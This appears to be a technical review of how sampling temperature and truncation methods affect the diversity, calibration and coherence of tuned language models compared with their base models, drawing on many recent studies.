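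On some prompts, the model's top token was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Jang and colleagues calculate that reducing those odds to 70/30 would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. On other prompts the odds were only about 40 to 1, and the same calculation gives a temperature between 4 and 5. A temperature that corrected one prompt would be far too high or too low for another. The average entropy over many prompts can match the base model's despite these errors.

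GPT-4o has no public base model for comparison, so Jang and colleagues also tested open models at ordinary settings. In the OLMo 2 family, the average total variation distance from the stated probabilities was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as SFT. The base models were also unreliable, and all three that the researchers compared with their tuned versions failed on both five-option targets.

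Researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and compared its answers to survey questions with those of real respondents. Across 20 questions, a moderate increase in temperature, to 1.5, reduced the total variation distance between the two sets of answers by only 0.015. Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description reduced it by 0.112. Unlike temperature, changes to the prompt can change which answer ranks first.

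*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a wider sweep, from T = 0.5 to T = 5, on 12 existing models, some of them instruction-tuned. The metric was Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far probability has to move along the number line. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 3 reduced the distance from 0.246 to 0.209. Models fine-tuned to produce the requested distributions did better at T = 1 than the larger models at any temperature that still gave a meaningful share of valid answers.

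### A match on longer answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran an entropy-matched comparison on full mathematical solutions. Their tuned model was trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for correct final answers and no preference tuning. The comparison therefore can't measure the effect of human preferences, but it avoids two weaknesses of the random-number test because the outputs are long and no SFT stage comes between the base and tuned models.

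Yue and colleagues sampled the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy was about the same. On one set of competition problems, raising the temperature to 0.9 increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. They then counted the problems that each model solved at least once in many attempts, a measure that rewards trying different approaches. The trained model solved slightly more problems at the higher temperature, but still fewer than the base model. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of this gap.

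Invalid text is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because the matching temperature was below 1 and the trained model's performance stayed fairly stable across the temperatures tested. More likely, the extra randomness produced different wordings or variations of the same approaches, while the approaches that the base model occasionally found stayed rare. The experiment didn't test this directly. It also matched only the average entropy over each set of problems, so the two models' entropies may have differed widely on individual problems.

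### Whether the base model's entropy is the right target

Equal entropy can hide differences even without any tuning. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave OLMo-1B the first few tokens of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. OLMo-1B is a base model, so the results don't show the effects of preference tuning. Their measure, a form of conditional entropy based on text embeddings, estimates the number of distinguishable continuations beyond the variety explained by the openings. The real text scored 339 and the model's ordinary samples scored 297.

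At about T = 1.9, the model's score matched that of the training data, but its text still differed from the real text. Only 93% of the output fell within the range of the real continuations. The output was also less predictable under a separate language model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94, against 4.68 for the real text.

Wu and Farnia recommend a different method, which generates several continuations and gives the unusual ones more weight. With this method, 98% of the output fell within the range of real text, and the negative log-likelihood was 3.71, lower than the heated model's 4.94. But real text scored 4.68, so the reweighted output was too predictable, and heating came closer on this measure. The stronger evidence against heating is that 7% of its output fell outside the real range.

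The base model's entropy is also a doubtful standard for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of generated text with the model's average log loss on human text, which is higher when the model gives the actual tokens lower probability. The two should be equal, but in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, entropy exceeded log loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. After a model generated an unlikely token, the text that followed became even more random. Yang and colleagues instead found that uncertainty fell over the course of a text, probably because they had discarded the low-probability tokens that start this process.

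Cao and colleagues found their base models too random, while Wu and Farnia found theirs not varied enough, but the two studies used different measures. Incoherent text can add a lot of token entropy without adding many distinguishable meanings. The texts also differed in length, with up to 1,024 tokens in Cao and colleagues' study and at most 64 in Wu and Farnia's. In long texts, some of the base model's entropy comes from its mistakes, so raising a tuned model's temperature until it matches that entropy would make its text more random than human writing. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, in the largest models to below their log loss on human text. Those models could benefit from some extra entropy, though not necessarily as much as the base model has.

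## How and at what temperature the text breaks down

In the random-integer test, a higher temperature moved much of the extra probability to tokens that weren't numbers. Software can discard such an answer and draw again. In a longer text, an unsuitable token can be drawn at every step, and a single one can ruin everything after it. Most texts can therefore become faulty at temperatures that barely change which words are likely.

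### How a small leak takes over

Suppose that at some point in a story four tokens would fit, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005. The vocabulary also contains 50,000 tokens that wouldn't fit, each with a probability of one in 100 million. (The total is slightly over 1, which the temperature formula corrects.)

| | T = 1 | T = 1.1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
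| All unsuitable tokens together | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| Favourite's share among the four suitable tokens | 97% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| 300-token texts with at least one unsuitable token | 14% | 54% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability and then rescales. Before rescaling, each unsuitable token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, a factor of 10,000, while the second-best suitable token's rises by a factor of seven. The unsuitable tokens become more likely in total than the suitable ones only because there are 50,000 of them, since each is still about 700 times less likely than the least likely suitable token.

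The simplified model by Verine and colleagues started with a leak of 1%. Here the leak starts at 0.05% and reaches 1% by T = 1.2, when the favourite's share has dropped by only three percentage points. At that temperature, nearly every text contains an error, and the user has gained very little variety.

The last row of the table assumes that every position is like this one and that the draws are independent. Real positions vary widely, and errors tend to come in runs, as Cao and colleagues' results for base models suggest.

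### Why the loss compounds

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the trade-off between validity and diversity to poor order calibration and poor shape calibration in a model's next-token probabilities. They count a token as valid if at least one acceptable text can still follow it. Order calibration is good if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. Shape calibration is good if each valid token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable texts that continue from it. In the example above, the order is right because the four suitable tokens outrank all the others. The shape is wrong if equally many good stories could follow each of the four, because their probabilities differ.

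Temperature leaves a wrong order as it is. It can improve the shape, but only by raising the unsuitable tail as well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this cost compounds with length, even if the order is perfect. Their theorem assumes that each token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the one ranked above it, and that the number of valid tokens at a position doesn't depend on the earlier text. If at least a share 1 − ε of the outputs is valid, then

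diversity ≤ e^(−m·c(ε))

where m is the number of branching steps, meaning positions with at least two valid tokens. The positive number c(ε) grows as the validity requirement becomes stricter and approaches ln 2. Diversity here is the exponential of the entropy among valid outputs, divided by the number of valid outputs. It equals 1 only when all valid outputs are equally likely.

Suppose a step has two valid tokens, the second with q times the probability of the first, and 99% of outputs must be valid. The invalid tokens' share of the probability is q², which can't exceed 1%, so q is at most 0.1. The step then offers at most 1.36 effective choices instead of 2, or 68% of the maximum, and after ten such steps at most 2% of the maximum diversity is left. A higher temperature would bring q closer to 1 and even out the two valid tokens, but it would also increase the invalid tokens' share.

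The theorem uses a severe standard of comparison, since even a base model doesn't make all acceptable texts equally likely. It explains why raising the temperature reduces validity, but it doesn't show that a tuned model must break down before it reaches its base model's diversity.

To test the prediction exactly, the researchers asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for two, three or four random digits and computed the probability of every possible sequence at each temperature, instead of drawing samples. At a given level of validity, the model lost more diversity on longer sequences, and more still when the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum. With three digits, a few sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but invalid outputs gained even more probability. Similarly, when the model was asked for a random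 US state, invalid answers took a substantial share of the probability before the states became close to equally likely. The exact tests stop at four digits, so the claim about long texts rests mainly on the theorem.

### What truncation can save

Truncation discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Besides top-p, which keeps the top tokens that together reach a probability of p, the common rules are top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p, which keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the top one. If the software applies them after temperature in the worked example, the unsuitable tokens keep these shares of the draws:

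| | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0% | 13% | 79% |
| Top-k at 40 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Min-p at 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Top-p fails at the higher temperatures because it works from the flattened probabilities. At T = 1.5 the four suitable tokens have only 83% of the total probability, so top-p must include more than 35,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 95%. Min-p would exclude all the unsuitable tokens up to about T = 6, but at T = 1.2 it would also exclude three of the four suitable ones.

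The order of truncation and temperature also matters. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates first. In the example, top-p would then keep only the favourite at any temperature, which stops the leak but leaves no variety.

Truncation works well in the example because all the suitable tokens rank first. To test how often this holds in real models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, start stories with "In" and forced a different candidate token to come next in each one. The model completed each story at T = 0, and a judge model scored the result. The 208th-ranked token led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which the judge marked down. The token "cartoons", ranked 42,273rd, led to a story that received full marks. A cut-off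 low enough to include "cartoons" would also admit many tokens like the 208th.

These labels are approximate. The judge agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time, and finishing each story at T = 0 gives the model a good chance to recover from an odd opening. At a high temperature, the rest of the story could also go wrong. Even so, the overlap between valid and invalid tokens increased at each of three successive positions, and larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better than small ones.

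Errors in the token ranking also compound across positions. Suppose that at each of 20 positions, any cut-off that admits at most 5% invalid tokens has to drop 20% of the valid continuations. If 90% of the finished texts must be valid, at most two positions can exceed that 5%. The other 18 each lose a fifth of the valid continuations, so less than 2% of all valid texts remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this kind of bound for every rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens, including rules that adapt the cut-off at each step. The proof assumes that the sampler picks uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Real samplers pick likelier tokens more often, which makes it less risky to keep many tokens.

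To estimate how much ranking errors reduce diversity in practice, the researchers built an oracle filter that used the judge's labels to admit only valid tokens at the first two positions. The model then continued normally. For the ordinary methods, they tried temperatures from 0.01 to 3 and several cut-offs, and reported the most diverse setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The average embedding distance was 0.25 without truncation, 0.25 with top-p, 0.29 with min-p, 0.33 with top-k and 0.40 with the oracle. Top-k recovered about half of the difference between plain sampling and the oracle. The spread around each score, from 0.11 to 0.15, is as large as most of these gaps. The oracle also drew uniformly from 1,000 approved first tokens, so part of its lead may come from a flatter distribution.

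Sometimes a model ranks all the valid tokens first, but the usual sampling rules put the cut-off in the wrong place. This happened when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. A cut-off that kept exactly as many tokens as there were valid ones at each step achieved perfect validity and full diversity. A high temperature can restore variety on such a task if the software is told how many tokens to keep at each step, but nobody knows that number for a story.

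### Where models have broken down

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. At T = 1, both printed stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. At T = 1.4, one printed story is readable and different, with a Dr. Amari whose sister has cancer. The other begins with Dr. Amelia again, contains a non-word within its first few words, and ends in scraps of program code. Across 100 stories, the higher temperature produced more varied details but also many non-words.

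The same researchers stopped raising the temperature when nearly every reply became incoherent. The last usable temperature was 1.5 without truncation, 1.7 with top-p at 0.9, 2.5 with top-k at 180, and 4 with min-p at 0.1. The methods rank in the same order as in the worked example, again because top-p admits more of the tail as the tail grows.

Accuracy fell well before the text became unreadable. Slocum and colleagues trained another DPO model from a supervised version of Mistral-7B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On the easy problems, its single-attempt accuracy was 34% at T = 1, 26% at T = 1.1 and 16% at T = 1.2. On the hard problems, the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 49% at T = 1 to 54% at T = 1.1, then fell to 22% at T = 1.2. Sumita and colleagues also saw quality fall sharply above T = 1.0.

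Other models degrade much less as temperature rises. La Rosa tested 13 tuned open models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, which the models answered with written reasoning. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Qwen3-4B lost none. Newer models weren't reliably more robust. Of two released in 2026, Qwen3.5-9B was among the six with the large losses and Gemma-4-E4B was not.

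At T = 1.3, more of the fragile models' outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but the number of wrong answers didn't rise. A judge model inspected samples of Llama-3.1-8B's unfinished outputs. It classed all of those from T = 1.3 as degenerate text, and those from T = 0.7 as coherent but cut off by the length limit. Each task had only 50 questions, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the Llama models also collapsed when La Rosa ran them with different software.

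In La Rosa's extended test up to T = 2, all three models sampled without truncation eventually fell below half their T = 0.7 accuracy. Top-p delayed this drop in half of the cases, and min-p delayed it further. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose original scores lie within a set distance of the best one, prevented it up to T = 2. At T = 0.7 and 1.0, where accuracy held up without truncation, truncation brought no clear gain.

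In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) found that output from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini began to break down between T = 1.33 and T = 1.67. The model had to guess the rule behind a few examples and write it as a Python function. At T = 1.67 and T = 2, a substantial share of replies contained no function that software could read. Adding top-p truncation at 0.95 removed all of these failures, but the number of functions that behaved differently was no higher than at T = 1.33. The share of problems solved had already stopped improving at T = 1.0.

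Two smaller observations fall in the same range. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026), Llama-2-7B-chat's English-to-Chinese translations averaged 1.2 times the length of the source in characters at T = 1 and 46 times at T = 1.5. The model's sample translation was already garbled at T = 0.1, so it struggled with this task even at low temperature. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model choosing between brands in a simulated shopping study began to give nonsensical replies above T = 1.8.

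The highest breakdown temperature was found for code. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) measured coverage, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 100 attempts. On short Python functions, coverage rose from 85% at T = 0.8 to a peak of 91% at T = 2.6, then fell steeply near T = 3. Between T = 0.8 and T = 2.6, structural differences between the correct programs rose from 0.072 to 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls its starting point the "base model", but this was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had already been instruction-tuned, so its good results at high temperatures aren't evidence about base models.

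Coverage can also stay high when most attempts fail. If only 5% of attempts at a problem succeed, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so most of the programs at T = 2.6 could be broken without lowering the score. Fithian and colleagues' main runs used top-p at 0.95, and the temperature sweep probably did too.

Stories can also stay readable at T = 2 if truncation is strict, though the higher temperature then changes them little. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat a single prompt, "Write a story", at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, with top-k at 50. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales and found them easy to understand overall. Each extra unit of temperature added about 0.3 points of novelty and made the stories about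 0.24 points harder to follow. In a separate set of 100 stories per temperature, those generated at higher temperatures were hardly further in meaning from the T = 0 story than those generated at lower ones.

| Model | Task | Truncation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (La Rosa) | Exam answers of about 400 tokens | None | Loses 38 points by T = 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (La Rosa) | The same | None | No loss at T = 1.3 |
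| Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO (Slocum and colleagues) | Chat replies | None | Nearly always incoherent above T = 1.5 |
| The same | The same | Min-p at 0.1 | Nearly always incoherent above T = 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Lee and colleagues) | Short Python functions | None | Many unreadable replies at T = 1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (Fithian and colleagues) | Python functions, 100 attempts | Probably top-p at 0.95 | Coverage falls near T = 3 |
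| Llama 2-Chat 70B (Peeperkorn and colleagues) | Stories of at least 300 tokens | Top-k at 50 | Still readable at T = 2 |

### Why there is no single breaking point

Length accounts for some of the variation in the temperature at which text breaks down. In the worked example at T = 1.2, a 300-token text has a 95% chance of containing an unsuitable token, while a 20-token answer has a 19% chance. In La Rosa's extended test, each of the three models collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where the answers were about half as long.

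Models also differ in how unlikely their unsuitable tokens are at T = 1. If each unsuitable token in the example were 100 times less likely, the leak would reach 1% at T = 1.5 instead of T = 1.2. A difference too small to notice at T = 1 can therefore greatly change the temperature at which the text breaks down. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) accounts for this variation by choosing a temperature for each model separately. It plots the logarithm of token entropy against temperature and finds the point where the curve starts to bend upwards. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

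The task determines how much a single bad token matters. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 maths solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had got right at T = 0. Where the model was about to write a whole number, they substituted likely alternatives and let it finish at T = 0. At some of these places, a different number led to a wrong final answer. In one problem, writing 30 instead of 20 for the price of a pair of shoes changed the total from 115 to 105. Truncation can't reliably prevent such errors, because the wrong number may be one of the model's most likely tokens.

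This seems to conflict with La Rosa's finding that models sampled at high temperature mostly fail by producing degenerate text. The two failures probably dominate under different conditions. Without truncation, unlikely tokens from the tail of the distribution ruin an answer before a wrong number can matter. At T = 1.3, the best truncation method for each fragile model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7, so the tail had caused most of the loss. Troshin and colleagues used truncation throughout and went to higher temperatures, where plausible but wrong tokens become more common. A story can tolerate more of these tokens than a calculation can, because it has fewer positions where only one token will do.

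Text can break down at low temperatures too. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes earlier work in which two older families of base models, GPT-2 and Pythia, produced repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones. Current models can still get stuck in loops when they read very long documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that once the input reached 128,000 tokens, almost every affected model fell into endless repetition most often at T = 0 and least often at T = 1. A higher temperature gives the model a chance to leave a loop, so T = 0 isn't the safest setting for such inputs.

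### Whether tuned models tolerate more heat

Yang and colleagues' measurements of branching factor show that tuned models usually have more concentrated probabilities than their base models. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) also attributes one of its results to narrower distributions in fine-tuned models, especially reasoning models. Intuitively, a model with more concentrated probabilities should stay coherent at a higher temperature.

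If tuning had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the tuned model would break down at a higher temperature than the base model but with exactly the same diversity, so the higher limit would be of no use.

However, a strong preference for one good token does not by itself protect a model from drawing unsuitable tokens at high temperature. Suppose a base model gave the four suitable tokens in the worked example probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, with the same unsuitable tail. At T = 1.5, it would draw unsuitable tokens 13% of the time, compared with 17% for the sharper model. A model can tolerate a higher temperature if its unsuitable tokens have low probability, but tuning can make the favourite dominant without lowering that probability. Such a model would need a higher temperature to recover its variety but would be no better able to tolerate it.

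There is fairly good evidence that tuning affects how well a model tolerates high temperatures, but not that it always helps. La Rosa compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Hermes-3-8B, a different tuned model made from the same base model. Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, half as many as the Llama version. The difference must come from the later training, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two is closer to the base model. La Rosa also cites a 2026 study by Kabir Grover, which concluded that robustness to temperature depends mainly on instruction tuning, but even the most robust models scored only 11 to 30% on the study's synthetic tasks. Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy of base and chat models directly, and the largest chat model held up much better than its base model, but they tested nothing above T = 1.

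### The temperatures that providers offer

Default temperatures are mostly below the point where text breaks down. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 1.0 in the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 0.6 in the settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mistral suggested 0.15 for its instruct models. Models aren't always stable in this range, since Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.0.

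OpenAI caps temperature at 2, but GPT-4o-mini produced unreadable functions at settings within that limit. People who run open models can go higher, as Slocum and colleagues did, but even with min-p, their model became unusable at less than a quarter of the temperature that Jang and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o's most lopsided answers.

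## Stories, poems and open questions: do heated chat models reach base-model diversity?

If heating a chat model (raising its temperature above 1) can restore its base model's diversity anywhere, it should do so in open-ended writing. A request for a story or a poem has many good answers, and Verine and colleagues' token counts showed that more tokens are acceptable at each point in such text than in a program or a calculation.

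Testing this takes three scores on the same prompts and the same measure of diversity, D. One comes from the tuned model at an ordinary temperature, one from the tuned model at a higher temperature T, and one from its own base model. The share of the gap that heating recovers is then

[D(tuned, T) − D(tuned, 1)] / [D(base) − D(tuned, 1)]

A share of 0 means that heating changed nothing, and a share of 1 means that the heated model's diversity score matches the base model's. Most of the studies below compare a tuned model with its base model at one temperature. One compares the same tuned models at two settings, and no study makes both comparisons.

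Nothing in the mathematics rules out a share of 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures diversity by the effective number of outputs. This is one divided by the chance that two samples are identical, and under sequence-level temperature it equals

N(T) = [Σ q(y)^(1/T)]² / Σ q(y)^(2/T)

where q(y) is the tuned model's probability for output y. In the pet example, the base model had 2.2 effective answers and the tuned model 1.5. The paper proves that N never falls as T rises. It starts from the number of outputs tied for most likely and approaches the number of outputs that have any probability at all. Because softmax gives every token some probability, that upper limit includes every garbled string the model could write. A hot enough model will therefore reach the base model's score on this measure, and the practical question is whether its answers are still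 usable when it does.

### The first comparisons, at T = 1

The early studies found a diversity gap but did not try to close it. Kirk and colleagues sampled their summaries at T = 1 and compared the RLHF model with the SFT model, so they tested neither a heated model nor the base model. They trained with a KL weight of 0.05. Under the ideal formula, that weight raises the odds implied by the reward to the 20th power, and only a sequence-level temperature of 20 would reverse this. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* compared training stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite it for tracing the loss of diversity on creative tasks to the reward-based stage.

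*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on three tasks. In the first, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, giving each a name, an age, a nationality, a personality type and a review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. In the second, the models continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, for up to 128 tokens. In the third, they wrote 100 short backgrounds for the head of a startup. The chat model's customers resembled one another more than the base model's did, its sentences about Hopper fell into distinct clusters, and its next-token entropy was lower.

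Mohammadi also steered the chat model away from its usual response partway through an answer, and it returned to that response. Conjecture had seen much the same with text-davinci-002 at T = 0. Mohammadi sampled at T = 1, so ordinary randomness doesn't remove the tendency to return.

The study defines temperature as a number no greater than 1 and treats T = 1 as the setting for maximum variation, so it never tested the chat model above that. Two of its measures would also reveal little about the effect of raising the temperature. The entropy covers only the five most likely tokens, so it omits most of the tail that a higher temperature raises. The similarity scores for the Hopper sentences depend on which words the sentences share, so they measure wording, although Mohammadi presents them as evidence about meaning.

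### Base poems against tuned poems

West and Potts asked three 70-billion-parameter models (the Llama 3.1 base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model) for four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they took five random poems from each model and paid people to compare them in pairs. People judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate contests of 60 comparisons each. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model ranked the 15 poems based on the votes, and the top poem won.

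| Contests won, out of four | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The originality result is unlikely to be luck. The base model wrote a third of the poems, so if all the poems were equally original, it would have won all four contests about 1% of the time. The tuned models' four wins on pleasantness are weaker evidence, since together they wrote two thirds of the poems and would have won all four contests 20% of the time by chance. The base poems' median place in the preference rankings, 10.5 out of 15, is a better sign that readers disliked them. Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34).

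The printed poems show how narrow the tuned models' output had become. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and all five of its coffee poems contain the words "Lifting fog". The base model's coffee poems include one about adenosine receptors, which won on originality, and one about poison and unrequited love.

This kind of contest rewards the single most original poem, not the diversity of the set. A varied set is more likely to contain an unusual poem, but five nearly identical odd poems could also win. West and Potts didn't enter any poems sampled at raised temperatures, and their tests at temperatures up to 3.0 covered only random integers. Raising the temperature could plausibly stop poems from opening with "Softly", since that is a single choice at the start, but the rest of the poem might be no more original.

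### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counted distinct answers instead of measuring distances between them. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *Verbalized Sampling*.) The study gave 20 chat models 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real ChatGPT conversations, and drew ten answers to each at T = 1. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other, so changing only the character names did not make a story different. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs made these decisions and agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

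In ten responses, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Smaller models gave more, with 5.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 6.7 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In the printed examples, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times when asked for the best car of 2023, while eight people given the same question named eight different cars.

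The benchmark also has a score that takes quality into account. It assumes that a reader asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time, and it gives no credit for repeats:

utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8^10) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) u_i

Here u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10 if the answer is new, and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gave one perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would score 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36. The small Llama 3.2 gave the most distinct answers of all the models but scored only 2.81, while the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 4.63 with 5.7 distinct answers. A heated model could likewise give many distinct answers that few people want.

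The researchers call T = 1 the best case for diversity because most interfaces have lower defaults or discard unlikely tokens. But users can choose higher temperatures, which the study didn't test. It also tested no base models, so it can't show how much of the sameness came from tuning. Model size may have a separate effect, since in West and Potts's random-number test the larger base model's numbers were also less evenly distributed than the smaller one's.

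Its most useful result for the question of temperature is that three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when asked for a different answer each time. On 100 prompts, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for eight answers, one after another in the same conversation. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model to give unique answers, helped only marginally.

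These models could therefore still write the missing answers, but gave them a low probability when prompted with only the question. Raising the temperature can restore the most diversity in such cases. But it makes every unlikely token more likely, good or bad, whereas a model that can see its earlier answers shifts probability towards answers it hasn't given.

Different ways of asking for several answers at once seem to work about equally well. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model to write a set of answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking for all the answers, using questions that have many valid ones. With up to 100 answers allowed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% of the valid answers when asked plainly and 89% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. This suggests that the gain comes mainly from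 writing the answers together and the stated probabilities add little.

### Chat models at T = 2

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature of chat models on open questions. They chose 100 prompts from real conversations, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They tested more than 70 models, reported 25 in detail, and drew 50 answers to each prompt from every model. For each set of 50 answers, they averaged the embedding similarity of all pairs, where 1 means identical. They did this at T = 1.0 with top-p 0.9, and again at T = 2.0 with min-p 0.1.

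| Average similarity within a set of answers | T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | T = 2.0, min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 92% of sets | 81% of sets |
| Above 0.8 | 79% of sets | 61% of sets |

The hotter setting made the answers more varied, but those in most sets were still very similar. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the models with their base versions, so how much of the diversity gap the hotter setting closed is unknown. The two columns may also cover different models, since several commercial interfaces don't offer min-p. The paper's text describes the second column as percentages of "response pairs", but the caption for the same data refers to averages for each prompt.

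Both settings also allow less variety than their temperatures suggest, because they cut off unlikely tokens. Jiang and colleagues call the first one "maximally aggressive sampling", but top-p at 0.9 can discard up to a tenth of the probability at every step. The second setting uses min-p at 0.1 and T = 2. If the software applies temperature first, this keeps only tokens that were at least 1% as likely as the most likely token at T = 1, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of probability ratios, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

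An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a chat model has written "Time is a" and now gives "river" 91%, "thief" 4% and ten other images 0.5% each:

| | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1 | T = 2, min-p 0.1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 100% | 91% | 83% | 51% |
| "thief" | 0% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ten other images together | 0% | 5% | 0% | 38% |
| Chance that two answers use different images | 0% | 17% | 29% | 71% |

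With truncation, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 adds one new image. Without truncation, T = 2 brings in all twelve, but it would also bring in thousands of unsuitable tokens that the example leaves out. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested a cautious form of heating, in which truncation excludes the rarest ideas along with the unsuitable tokens.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the experiment on related grounds. They cite a reanalysis of human ratings in which min-p showed no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling. They argue that the failure of one sampler is not evidence about other changes made when sampling, and they are right that it can't establish what temperature does. An earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that the solution must come from training, but the revised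 version describes sampling methods as "an important part of the solution".

Their second objection is that Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, although any two sensible answers to the same question will be far more alike than that. Using answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

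A model that produced a new idea every time would thus still score about 0.7, so heating has only a narrow range in which to show an effect. The fall in the share of sets scoring above 0.8, from 79% to 61%, may be a larger part of the possible improvement than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that the heated answers exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as their different-idea pairs. But if the original figures are averages over whole sets, that ratio compares averages with single pairs, and an average over many pairs varies less than a single pair.

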